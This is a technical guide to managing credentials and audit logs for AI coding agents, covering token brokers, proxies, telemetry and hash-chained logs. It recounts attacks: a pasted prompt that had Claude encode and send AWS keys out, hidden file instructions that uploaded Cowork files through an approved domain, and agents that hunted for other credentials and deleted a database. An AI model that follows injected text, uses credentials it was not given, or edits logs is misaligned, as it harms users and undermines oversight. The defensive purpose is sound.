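An agent's token can also leak when the agent behaves correctly. Codex's cloud service copies a user's repository into a container, an isolated environment for running programs, and works on it there. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026), each task logged in to GitHub with a short-lived token.

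Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found that the service did not properly check GitHub branch names, so an attacker could run commands inside the container and obtain the token. According to BeyondTrust's announcement, reproduced in MEA Tech Watch's *AI Coding Agent Flaw Exposed*, the impact went beyond a single user because Codex had access to connected repositories. The researchers told OpenAI in December 2025, and OpenAI fixed all the reported issues before the findings became public in March 2026.

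The token's short lifetime made theft harder but did not prevent it. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that the researchers automated the process so they could use a token before it expired. BeyondTrust benefits from the attention because it sells products that control this kind of access, but OpenAI's fixes support the finding.

A narrower scope would have limited the damage even if a thief used the token before its short lifetime ended. A thief with a token for one repository can access only that repository, and a read-only token does not let them push malicious code. Tighter rules on who could start Codex would have done little, because the flaw exposed the credential that Codex used on GitHub. The strongest defence is to keep the token out of the container and have a credential broker, a trusted program outside the container,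 add it to approved requests.

### Should an agent have its own identity?

The formula for effective permission includes the owner's rights, so a team has to decide who the owner is. An agent can act as the user who started it or have its own account. Anthropic treats this as an open question and suggests the answer may be "a blend of the two".

Letting the agent act as the user is simpler because nobody has to set up a new account. The agent can never do more than the user could, and when the user loses access to a repository, their personal access tokens stop working there too. People also know whom to ask about what the agent did.

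The drawback is that users usually have far more access than any one task needs. When an administrator asks an agent to fix a typo, the agent runs with the administrator's rights unless a narrower token limits them. Scheduled jobs are also a poor fit, because a nightly job that runs as one employee may stop working when that employee changes teams.

An agent with its own account can have rights that match its job. The `auth.ts` agent could have write access to only one repository, even if its users can write to many. The team can revoke that access without locking anyone out, and the job can continue if someone leaves. GitHub recommends apps over personal tokens for long-lived integrations.

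A separate account can also give people access that they shouldn't have. Suppose a company's shared agent can write to every repository, and any employee can send it requests. An employee with read-only access to the payments repository could ask the agent to change it. GitHub would accept the change because it checks the permissions of the agent's account, not those of the employee who made the request. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

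GitHub's tokens for apps that act on behalf of a user combine the two approaches. The app has its own identity and limits, but each token is also bound by the limits of the user it acts for. In the payments example, the agent could only read the repository while working for that employee. GitHub's logs list the user as the actor and note that an app made the request, which makes it easier to tell the agent's actions from the user's.

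These tokens last eight hours by default. The app can get new ones with a refresh token that lasts six months, so the refresh token needs to stay out of the agent's reach. Each user also has to authorise the app, which suits an agent that a developer is working with directly.

A nightly job has no user to ask, so a separate account with access to one repository suits it better. The team then has to control who can instruct the agent, because anyone who can edit the job's prompt, or the files the agent treats as instructions, can try to use the account's write access.

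## Can an agent use a credential without seeing it?

An agent can use a credential without seeing it if a credential broker outside the agent's reach holds the credential and applies it to the agent's requests. Simpler arrangements keep the credential out of the model's conversation but leave it where the agent's commands might read it.

Suppose the agent has fixed `auth.ts` and the fix is on a GitHub branch. To open a pull request, the agent needs to send one request to GitHub's API with a valid token. The table shows what happens to that request under four arrangements.

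| Arrangement | What happens to the request | Where the token exists | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness removes the token from the agent's shell | GitHub refuses it | The developer's terminal | The developer, and programs outside the filtered shell |
| A wrapper fills in the token when the command runs | GitHub accepts it | A secret store, and the command's process while it runs | The command, and often other programs on the machine |
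| A proxy adds the token outside the sandbox | GitHub accepts it if the proxy forwards it | The proxy | Whoever controls the proxy |
| A trusted service opens the pull request | GitHub accepts the service's own request | The service | Whoever controls the service |

### Removing secrets from the agent's shell

Programs often receive secrets through environment variables, which are named values that a program inherits from the program that started it. If a developer's terminal has a variable called `GITHUB_TOKEN`, every command started there normally receives it, including a test that might print it.

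In Codex, the `shell_environment_policy` setting controls which environment variables reach the commands the agent runs. According to *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026), the default in April 2026 was to pass on every variable except those with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names. OpenAI had originally passed on only a small core set to avoid leaking credentials, but a later code change made the full environment the starting point.

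In the example, Codex removes `GITHUB_TOKEN` before running the agent's command. GitHub refuses the request because it has no token, and the developer has to open the pull request. So the filter stops the agent from both seeing and using the credential. That suits secrets the task doesn't need, such as a payment service key that the developer happened to load.

The filter checks only variable names, so it lets through `DB_PASSWORD` and also `DATABASE_URL`, which often contains a password. It removes `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM`, a harmless setting for a machine-learning library, because the name contains "TOKEN". An allowlist avoids this guesswork. OpenAI's *Config basics* gives an example that passes on only `PATH` and `HOME`. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, a project's `.codex/config.toml` can override a user's settings once the user trusts the project, so reviewers should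 check that file for changes to the filter.

The filter does not protect secrets in files. Vaughan, in *Credential Exfiltration Defence in Depth*, pairs it with a sandbox that blocks the network, so a command that finds a password on disk cannot send it to an outside server. The password can still reach the model's provider if the command prints it. OpenAI has its staff keep Codex's own logins in the operating system's credential store instead of a plain-text file.

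Automated jobs are especially exposed because they often receive secrets as environment variables and run unattended. Vaughan reports that Elad Meged of the security company Novee demonstrated this in August 2026. A single GitHub issue, opened from an account with no rights in the repository, was enough to reach the secrets of automated jobs in the vendors' own repositories for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. Gemini CLI also had a flaw that let a malicious settings file run commands before the sandbox started. A job that reads text from strangers is safer if its environment contains no valuable secrets.

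### Filling in the secret when a command runs

AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes a plugin for Claude Code, Codex and other agents. The team keeps its GitHub token in AWS Secrets Manager, a service that stores secrets and releases them to authorised programs. The model writes a reference where the token would go:

```bash
asm-exec -- curl \
  -H "Authorization: Bearer {{resolve:secretsmanager:team/github-token}}" \
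  -d @pull-request.json \
  https://api.github.com/repos/example-company/payments/pulls
```

The request then goes through these steps:

1. A `PreToolUse` hook checks whether the command asks Secrets Manager for a secret's value directly. It doesn't, so the hook lets it through.
2. The wrapper program, `asm-exec`, fetches the token and puts it in place of the reference.
3. The wrapper starts `curl`, which sends the request to GitHub.
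4. GitHub opens the pull request, and the model receives GitHub's reply.

If the model's call had requested the token's value, the hook would have denied it and returned an instruction to use a reference instead. The hook covers requests made through the AWS command line, scripts that use AWS libraries, and MCP tools.

The token stays out of the conversation unless the command prints it. While the command runs, the token is in the wrapper's memory and in `curl`'s arguments, which other programs can read on many systems. The agent also chooses the command and the address, so a prompt injection that changes the address could send the token to the wrong server.

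AWS calls the plugin "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary". The wrapper needs permission to read the secret and normally uses credentials available in the agent's own environment, so the hook is usually the main barrier between the agent and the plaintext secret. But a hook cannot track everything a permitted program does. It also loads only when a session starts, so a developer who installs the plugin mid-session has no hook until they restart. AWS recommends adding narrow permissions, monitoring and network restrictions.

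1Password (2026), which makes a password manager, announced a related integration with Codex in May. The developer keeps a project's variables in 1Password, and Codex manages them through an MCP server. The server can list the variables' names, but 1Password designed it not to return their values. When the application runs, 1Password puts the values into that process's memory. To open the pull request, the agent could run a script that expects `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and the script would receive the token without the model writing or reading it.

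Writing for 1Password in *Secure your Codex workflows without exposing secrets*, 1P_Blake claims that secrets "never leave 1Password". That is too strong, because the application receives them, as the same post explains. The agent may have written that application. If the agent added a line that prints the token to debug a failed login, the harness would return the token to the model with the rest of the output.

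Vaughan cites a study in which Chen and colleagues examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people share for use with agents. They found credential leaks in 520 of the skills, and print and logging statements caused 73.5% of the leaks. Vaughan also reports that in August 2026 Codex began removing secrets from the commands it displays and the history it replays. This helps when a developer shares or records a terminal, but the process that uses the secret still has it.

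1P_Blake also suggests having Codex search a repository for plaintext secrets, move them into 1Password and leave references in the code. This is a good way to clean up a project, but a model that finds a secret by reading the file has already seen it, so the developer should issue a new key and store that one.

### Adding the credential outside the sandbox

A proxy is a program that relays network traffic. In this arrangement it runs outside the sandbox, and the sandbox allows no other route to the network. The agent's command sends the pull request without a token. The proxy checks that the request is going to GitHub and that its rules permit this kind of request, then adds the token and forwards it. GitHub's reply comes back through the proxy.

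No command in the sandbox can print the token or send it to another address, because the token is never there. Anthropic says the same holds for any credential kept outside the sandbox, whether a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker is looking for it. The proxy must also keep the token out of the reply, because an outside service might repeat the request's headers in an error message.

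A command normally encrypts its traffic to GitHub, so the proxy has to decrypt the request, add the token, and encrypt it again. Programs in the sandbox therefore have to trust the proxy's certificate, and some need extra configuration to do so. The proxy can also read everything the agent exchanges with GitHub, including private code.

Claude Cowork keeps the user's own credentials in the host's keychain, outside its virtual machine, but code inside the machine could read a session token that carries fewer rights than the user has. A thief who copied the token could use those rights until someone revoked it. This is less strict than keeping every credential out, but the virtual machine needs some way to identify itself to Anthropic's services.

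### Letting a trusted service do the work

The agent can also hand the whole action to a service. To open a pull request, for example, the agent supplies a repository, a branch and a title. The service checks them, builds the request to GitHub, adds its token and returns a link to the pull request.

This restricts the agent more tightly than a general proxy does. The agent never writes a GitHub request, so it can do only what the service offers. If the service has no function for deleting branches, the agent cannot use it to delete one, even if the service's token allows deletion.

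An MCP server can use a credential on the agent's behalf without revealing it if the agent cannot read the server's files or memory. A server that runs under the developer's account and keeps its token in an ordinary settings file gives little protection, because a shell command may be able to open that file. The server can also have flaws. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) includes an example of putting an MCP server in a sandbox with the `codex sandbox` command.

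Services like these matter more for persistent agents, which keep working when no user is present to supply a password. OpenAI's *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes combining trusted control-plane services, Codex's sandbox, automatic review, agent identity and monitoring. A control plane is the software that manages the agents. Credentials are safer there because the agents' commands run in separate environments.

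*OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) describes an open-source platform with a similar separation. OpenAI started the platform, then donated it to the foundation behind OpenClaw, a persistent agent. The platform puts hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted workloads and adds sandboxes, reviews by language models and detailed permissions. In September 2026, Lin considered it ready for internal pilots, with version 1.0 due later that year.

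### The prompt that sent out cloud credentials

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, a researcher sent an employee a ready-to-paste prompt in an email that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. The prompt told Claude to read `~/.aws/credentials`, where AWS's command-line program keeps its keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The theft succeeded in 24 of 25 runs, and was possible because the agent could read a valuable credential.

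The theft was repeatable, but that success rate is for one well-written prompt, so it doesn't show how often such attacks work in general.

Judging intent failed because the user's own message contained the request for the keys. In an ordinary prompt injection, the user asks for a bug fix and a web page contains the request for the keys, so a reviewer can notice the conflict. Here, nothing in the conversation showed that the user hadn't understood what they were asking for. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

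Some ways of hiding secrets would have failed too:

| Control | Would it have stopped the theft? |
|---|---|
| Removing secret variables from the shell | No, the credentials were in a file |
| AWS's hook | No, it blocks direct requests for secrets in Secrets Manager, and the prompt made none |
| Searching outgoing text for key patterns | Probably not, because the prompt had Claude encode the contents |
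| Keeping the file outside the agent's sandbox | Yes |
| Blocking unfamiliar network destinations | Yes, unless someone approved the destination |

Claude Code's sandbox allows file reads by default, so a team that relies on it must block the credentials folder separately. The default network block would still have stopped the transfer. An approval prompt at that point would have protected less, because the employee already believed the task was legitimate.

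The file in this exercise, `~/.aws/credentials`, is also a problem for the AWS plugin. One of the plugin's two ways to fetch a secret uses AWS credentials on the machine, which developers often keep in that file. If those credentials can read every secret the team has moved into Secrets Manager, protecting the file matters more than before. Short-lived credentials for a role that can read only one secret would reduce the damage from a leak.

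The prompt was still dangerous after the exercise. When the team shared it in Slack, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack. The team then added a canary, a distinctive string that would show whether an agent had read the prompt.

### What a hidden key still permits

An agent that cannot read a key can still misuse the access it grants. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token in a proxy that added it to every request to Railway, the agent could still have sent the same deletion request, and Railway would have deleted the database. The proxy would have prevented this only if it had refused deletion requests or had been unavailable to the agent for that task.

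A broker therefore needs rules about actions as well as addresses. For the pull request, the proxy could allow requests that create pull requests in one repository and refuse everything else. Some services receive every operation at a single address, with the details in the request body. A proxy for these services has to interpret the body, which takes more work and leaves more room for mistakes.

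The token behind the broker should also be narrow, in case the broker's rules have a gap. Zandi, Sabic and Voytenko argue in *The end of credential sprawl for agents* (2026) that a vault makes a token harder to steal but doesn't limit what a thief can do with it. Their employer, the web-hosting company Vercel, sells an alternative in which an application uses its workload identity, instead of a stored secret, to request a short-lived token for each task. The code that requests such a token can generally read it, however, so protection depends on the token's short life and narrow scope rather than on concealment, as it does with a proxy.

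Useful agents often need permission to take powerful actions. Lin quotes an OpenAI engineer about Androidclaw, an internal agent that investigates problems people mention in team channels, writes a fix, opens a pull request and merges it. Such an agent can put bad code into a product whether or not it can see its GitHub token. If text in a channel misleads the agent, the broker will receive a well-formed request to merge from an agent with permission to merge. Preventing a bad merge requires a separate approval or a test the agent cannot change.

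### Files that left through an approved domain

Egress control limits where misused data can go. In OpenAI's published example of its own Codex settings, the network rules allow a Microsoft login address and all of OpenAI's domains, and block pastebin.com, where anyone can publish text. Codex's web tool uses OpenAI's stored copies of pages, so the agent's web requests don't go straight to a server that a stranger controls.

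A list of domains leaves open what the agent does at a permitted one. Claude Cowork had this problem. Its virtual machine could contact api.anthropic.com, which Cowork needs in order to work. An outside researcher reported that files could leave by this route:

1. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an API key that belonged to the attacker.
2. Claude followed the instructions and read other files in the workspace.
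3. Claude used the attacker's key to upload those files through Anthropic's Files API.
4. The network proxy saw an approved domain and let the upload through.
5. The files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

The attacker supplied a credential, so hiding the user's credentials made no difference. Anthropic concluded that an entry on a domain list is better understood as permission to use every function available at that domain.

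Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy forwards only requests that carry the session token Anthropic gave that machine, so it now stops requests that use the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data. The proxy has to run in the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other programs.

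Because the proxy runs inside the virtual machine, an agent that gained full control of the machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. Anthropic says that two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms work from outside the machine's operating system and would survive such a takeover.

A proxy that supplies credentials can prevent the same kind of leak at other services. If it removes any token sent from the sandbox and adds the team's own, the agent can't use an attacker's GitHub token. The agent could still use the team's token to post private code in a public issue, so the proxy or the token also has to limit which repositories the agent can write to.

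### What these arrangements cost

Every broker or proxy adds another program that has to work correctly. A broker that holds credentials for twenty services is an attractive target, because a flaw in it could expose all twenty. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up across its products, but its own custom-built proxy failed. That is a reason to use established software where possible and keep custom code small.

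Isolation can make a product less reliable. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran in a virtual machine, and any startup failure in that machine made Cowork unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's loop out and left code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some need to reach programs on the user's computer. Administrators now have to decide whether to trust those servers, as they would any other installed software. Companies' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

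Network rules can stop an agent from working. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* describes the default rules for OpenShell, a sandbox for agents. They fully cover Claude Code, partly cover OpenCode and don't cover Codex. Under these rules, the proxy blocks Codex's calls to OpenAI's model until someone writes a custom policy.

When Codex removes `GITHUB_TOKEN`, a tool that needs it may report only "authentication failed", with no sign that Codex caused the problem. Vaughan writes that the filter that removes it runs before any rules the user adds, so putting the variable on an allowlist doesn't restore it. A frustrated developer may turn the filter off, which exposes every other secret in the terminal unless they exclude those separately.

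An unexplained login error can also lead an agent to look for another credential, as happened at PocketOS. AWS's hook handles this better because its denial message includes instructions for using the secret without reading it. A team that removes a credential can similarly state in the agent's instructions that only the developer opens pull requests.

1Password requires the user to approve each interaction between Codex and 1Password. It says developers otherwise have to choose between slowing the work down and risking exposure, but frequent approvals also slow the work and cause approval fatigue. A trusted service can make approvals easier to judge by naming the action the agent has requested. Users can judge "Merge this pull request into the main branch?" more easily than a request to use `GITHUB_TOKEN`.

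The tokens themselves can cost little. Vercel's Pro plan charges $3 per 1,000 tokens requested, so an agent that requested a new token for each of 50 tool calls in a session would cost 15 cents. The developer time needed to set up and maintain the rules is likely to cost more. A developer already at the keyboard can remove the token and open the pull request by hand in a few seconds. A service that can only open pull requests is easier to justify for a nightly job on many repositories.

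## What do audit logs record, and what can they show afterwards?

An audit log records who did what and when. It can usually show afterwards what an agent did, and often which prompt led to the action, but it rarely shows whether anyone wanted the agent to take that action.

Suppose a team lets only people, not agents, push code, and a developer finds a commit on the main branch that nobody remembers pushing. Up to four kinds of record may describe that push, depending on the agent and the team's setup.

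### Four records of one push

The team's own hook can write a log. In Claude Code, a hook receives identifiers for the session, the prompt and the tool call, so a basic logging script needs only one command:

```bash
jq -c '{time: (now | todate), session_id, prompt_id, tool_use_id, tool_input}' \
  >> "$HOME/agent-log.jsonl"
```

This script records requests when it runs under `PreToolUse`, including any that Claude Code later refuses, but only successful calls when it runs under `PostToolUse`. The log file belongs to the developer, so an agent running outside a sandbox could edit it. Sending each entry to a separate server is safer. GitHub notes that some companies use hooks this way for Copilot's command-line program, because GitHub's audit log leaves out prompts that users send from their own computers.

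The harness can also report its own activity, which is called telemetry. Claude Code uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard, to send events to a server the company chooses. This export is off until somebody configures it. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, Claude Code records one event for the permission decision on a tool call and another for the result. Both leave out the command by default. Setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` adds the command, along with the identifier of any commit the agent makes with `git commit`.

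Administrators can fix the collector's address in managed settings, but unless they also fix `OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER`, a developer or even a repository's settings file can still turn the events off. The repository's file cannot redirect them, however. Codex also supports OpenTelemetry, and *Codex CLI Governance APIs* (Vaughan, 2026) shows how administrators can set it up for every developer.

A compliance export comes from the company that provides the model. OpenAI's *Governance* describes one for Codex, meant for audits and investigations. According to OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*, the logs are immutable files that each cover a period and become available within minutes. OpenAI offers the export only to Enterprise and Edu customers, so a team on the Business plan cannot get it, even though the team can create Codex access tokens.

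*Codex Enterprise Admin Guide* (Vaughan, 2026) says the export includes the user, session, prompt, tool approvals and tool results. Vaughan's list from two weeks later includes prompts and model responses but not tool results. A company should therefore check a real export before relying on it to explain a push.

The export also covers only work done under the company's account, so a developer who signed in with a personal account would leave no record there. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says OpenAI restricts its staff's Codex logins to its workspace, which makes their activity available in these logs.

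The code host logs the push when it arrives, whichever program sent it. According to GitHub's *What are audit logs?*, entries in GitHub's audit log include the account, repository, action and time. For actions outside the website, they also show how the account authenticated.

| Record | Who writes it | Who can alter it | What it omits | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook log | The team's script | Anyone who can write to the file, possibly including the agent | Actions that trigger no hook | As long as the team keeps it |
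| Claude Code telemetry | The harness | Whoever controls the collector; a developer may be able to stop new events | Prompts and commands, by default | As long as the collector keeps it |
| OpenAI's compliance export | OpenAI | Nobody, if the files are immutable as OpenAI states | Work outside the company's workspace | Up to 30 days |
| GitHub's audit log | GitHub | GitHub; it documents no way for customers to edit entries | The prompt and the local session | 7 days for Git events, 180 days for others |

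Because of the seven-day limit, a team that finds the push after ten days will have lost GitHub's entry unless it had been copying the log elsewhere. GitHub's *Investigation tools* says that Free and Team plans don't show Git events, and that organisations outside an enterprise account cannot stream the log to their own systems. GitHub's *Prepare for a security incident* recommends that enterprises set up streaming in advance, partly because some important events don't appear in the web interface.

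Claude Code deletes local transcripts after 30 days by default. This cleanup runs only when somebody uses Claude Code, so an idle laptop may hold older transcripts.

### Joining the records

No single identifier appears in all of these records. Suppose the agent was Claude Code, with detailed telemetry switched on and a logging hook in place. The team can work backwards from the commit:

1. The repository's history gives the commit's identifier, `4f2a91c`.
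2. GitHub's audit log shows a push to the repository at 14:32 on Monday, with the account and a hash of the token.
3. The team compares that hash with those of its own tokens and finds the one it issued for this developer's agent.
4. A search of the telemetry for `4f2a91c` finds the `git commit` call, with its session and prompt identifiers.
5. A search for the prompt identifier returns the other events from that prompt, including the `git push` call.
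6. The push's tool-call identifier leads to the matching entry in the hook log.

Sorted by time, the result might look like this. S is the session, P is the prompt, and T1 and T2 are the two tool calls.

| Time | Record | What happened | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:30:12 | Telemetry | The user submitted a prompt | S, P |
| 14:31:50 | Telemetry | `git commit` succeeded and created `4f2a91c` | S, P, T1 |
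| 14:32:04 | Hook log | The model requested `git push` | S, P, T2 |
| 14:32:05 | Telemetry | A hook failed without blocking | S, P |
| 14:32:05 | Telemetry | Claude Code accepted `git push`; source: `config` | S, P, T2 |
| 14:32:08 | GitHub | A push arrived | Account, token hash |

The team's push check had probably crashed and failed open. The source `config` means that Claude Code accepted the call without asking the user. The same value covers permission rules, the permission mode and approvals from earlier in the session, so it doesn't show which of these allowed the call. A separate event records changes to the permission mode, so the team can check whether the developer had turned prompts off.

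GitHub's entry has the weakest connection to the others because GitHub never receives Claude Code's identifiers. For a push, the team can use the commit identifier to match the entries. If the agent had deleted a branch instead, there would be no new commit to search for, and the team would have to rely on the account, the token and the time. Matching by time is inexact because a laptop's clock may differ from GitHub's by a few seconds or more.

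The session identifier in Codex's compliance export narrows the search less than a prompt identifier would. According to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, a session can include several prompts, so the team would also need the timestamps to find the right prompt.

Step 3 is easier if the team saves each token's hash, owner and purpose when it creates the token. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* gives a command for computing the SHA-256 hash and the search term `hashed_token` for finding events that used the token. GitHub's investigation guide says that following one token across all related events requires streaming, so a search on the website may not be enough.

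### Who gets the blame

The logs may attribute a push to the developer even if the agent decided to make it. In an ordinary Claude Code session, telemetry records every command and file edit under the developer's account, because the agent has no account of its own. If the agent also pushes with the developer's GitHub token, GitHub logs the push under the developer's account, so that entry alone cannot show whether the developer or the agent ran `git push`.

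Commit details don't prove who pushed a change, because Git lets whoever makes a commit enter any name as its author. The credential used for the push is better evidence. Since 2023, GitHub's log has been able to include a hash of the SSH key or deploy key as well as of a token, according to GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023). But a token's hash doesn't change when the token is stolen. The source address might reveal the theft, but only if the enterprise had already turned on the display of addresses.

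Sharing a token makes attribution harder still. If three teams run nightly agents with one GitHub token, all their pushes have the same account and token hash, so GitHub's log cannot show which team's agent made a bad push. If each job has its own token, the hash identifies the job.

Telemetry can lack the user's name. If Claude Code signs in with an API key or through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, its events contain only a session identifier and a `user.id`. The `user.id` is a random value stored in a file on the computer, and deleting the file produces a new one, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. Companies that use Claude Code this way need to add each user's identity to the telemetry themselves. When people call Claude from a shared Slack channel, it works under the organisation's identity, so the user fields don't reliably show who asked.

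GitHub can keep better records of its own agents because it runs both the agent and the code host. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* describes entries with a field that marks the actor as an agent, an identifier for the agent's session and the name of the person who started it. Commits by Copilot's coding agent also link to the session's logs, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). GitHub adds no such link when a Claude Code session pushes with a developer's personal token. In July 2026, GitHub began a public preview that lets enterprises export Copilot prompts, responses and tool calls, according to its *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026).

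### Detecting changes with a hash chain

A log is weak evidence if the agent or the developer could have edited it. A hash chain makes many edits detectable by giving each entry a hash that also depends on everything before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h_0. To check a log, an auditor recomputes every hash from the beginning and compares the results with the stored hashes.

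Suppose a log has five entries and the push is the third. Its hash is h_3 = H(h_2 ‖ e_3), and the fourth entry's hash is h_4 = H(h_3 ‖ e_4). If someone changes `git push` to `git pull` in the third entry, the recomputed h_3 doesn't match the stored one. If they delete the entry, the auditor computes H(h_2 ‖ e_4) for the entry that now comes third, and the result doesn't match the stored h_4.

However, anyone can run SHA-256, so a forger who can rewrite the whole file can change the third entry and then recompute h_3, h_4 and h_5. Removing the end of the log is even easier. If the forger deletes entries three to five, the first two still form a valid chain.

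The remedy is to store a copy of the latest hash, h_5, where the forger cannot change it. The last hash of a shortened or rewritten log will then not match the copy.

| What happens to the log | Does the chain alone reveal it? | Does it with h_5 stored elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 3 and leaves the hashes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone deletes entry 3 and leaves the other hashes | Yes | Yes |
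| Someone edits entry 3 and recomputes the later hashes | No | Yes |
| Someone deletes entries 3 to 5 | No | Yes |
| The hook never records the push | No | No |

The copy protects only entries logged before the team made it. If a script copies the latest hash every ten minutes, a forger can still rewrite up to the last ten minutes of entries.

Claude Code can also run several tool calls at once. Two copies of a logging hook may then read the same previous hash and break the chain, even though nobody has tampered with it. A safer design has the hooks send their entries to one program that adds the hashes in order.

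The missing push in the last row can be found only by checking another record. If GitHub's log shows a push made with the agent's token and the hook log has no matching entry, either the hook missed the action or someone used the token outside the agent. A second record can also show that logs were deleted. For example, users can delete the logs of GitHub Actions jobs, but each deletion creates an entry in GitHub's audit log.

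### What a complete log cannot explain

A log can show that the agent had permission to push without showing that anybody wanted it to. If the user approved the push at a prompt, Claude Code records `user_temporary` as the source of the decision, whether the user read the command carefully or clicked "Yes" out of habit.

If a prompt injection in a tool result leads an agent to send data out, Anthropic writes, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". The company therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model receives them, even though this adds delay. A full transcript might still contain the malicious text, so it can help an investigator who already suspects something. It won't necessarily contain the model's reasoning, because Claude Code removes that from exported conversations even at the most detailed setting.

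A hook log also omits actions that don't trigger the hook, such as web searches in Codex. If a permitted release script pushes code, the log contains the name of the script but not the push. GitHub still records the push because it receives it.

### Secrets in the logs

Detailed logs can leak secrets. With `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`, Claude Code exports full shell commands to the log collector, including the database password in a command that starts with `PGPASSWORD=`. Another setting exports the whole conversation with each model request, including file contents and command output. Anyone who can search the collector may be able to read passwords for systems they have no access to.

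The example hook script has the same problem because it saves the tool's entire input. A team can remove strings that match known key formats before writing each entry, but like any scanner, this will miss some secrets. GitHub's token fields store a hash instead, which lets investigators recognise a token without being able to use it.

Filters can also miss a second copy of the text they are meant to remove. Since version 2.1.287, Claude Code has put each exported prompt in two fields, `prompt` and `prompt_text`. An older filter that deletes only `prompt` would leave the full text in `prompt_text`.

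Keeping logs longer helps a team investigate a push that nobody noticed for months, but it also keeps any secrets in the logs longer. One compromise is to keep identifiers, times and decisions for a year and delete prompts and commands after a few weeks. The team could then still tell which session made an old push, but not what the user had asked for.

### When security software cannot see the agent

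Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs and file changes. In principle, this software provides a record that doesn't depend on the harness. But when companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why the software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that confines the agent's code also keeps the security software out, so the whole machine appears as one opaque process.

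As a partial remedy, Anthropic let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledged that this is not the same as live monitoring. Its *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* now describes a real-time stream, available on Team and Enterprise plans, that includes whether the user approved each action.

The stream removes much of the delay, but the events still come from Cowork. If a command in the virtual machine starts another program, the stream may contain only the command, whereas security software on an ordinary computer could observe both. A company that needs an independent record can log Cowork's network traffic outside the virtual machine, although encryption may hide the contents.

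### Decoy credentials

A honeytoken is a decoy that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it is a warning. For example, a team could create a cloud key that permits nothing, save it in a credentials file on a developer's laptop and set an alert for any attempt to log in with it. If the team puts a different key on each machine, the alert also shows which machine the key came from.

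A decoy credential can reveal a theft that looks normal in the other logs. In Anthropic's exercise with the malicious prompt, the thief would have taken a decoy in `~/.aws/credentials` along with the real keys. The team would have received an alert if the thief had tried the decoy, but not if the thief had used only real keys. The alert also comes after the theft, so the team should replace every real credential stored near the decoy.

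Coding agents and security tools can trigger false alarms. An agent that goes looking for another credential, as one did at PocketOS, may try the decoy. The team then learns that the agent uses credentials it was never given, even though no thief is involved. A secret scanner that tests keys by logging in will also set off the alert, so the team should exclude the decoy from its scans.

Unlike a decoy key, the canary string that Anthropic added to its Slack thread can't be used to log in. The team learns that an agent has read the thread only if the string later appears somewhere it monitors, such as the agent's prompts or output. The team can therefore detect an agent that reads the malicious prompt without acting on it, which a decoy key would miss.
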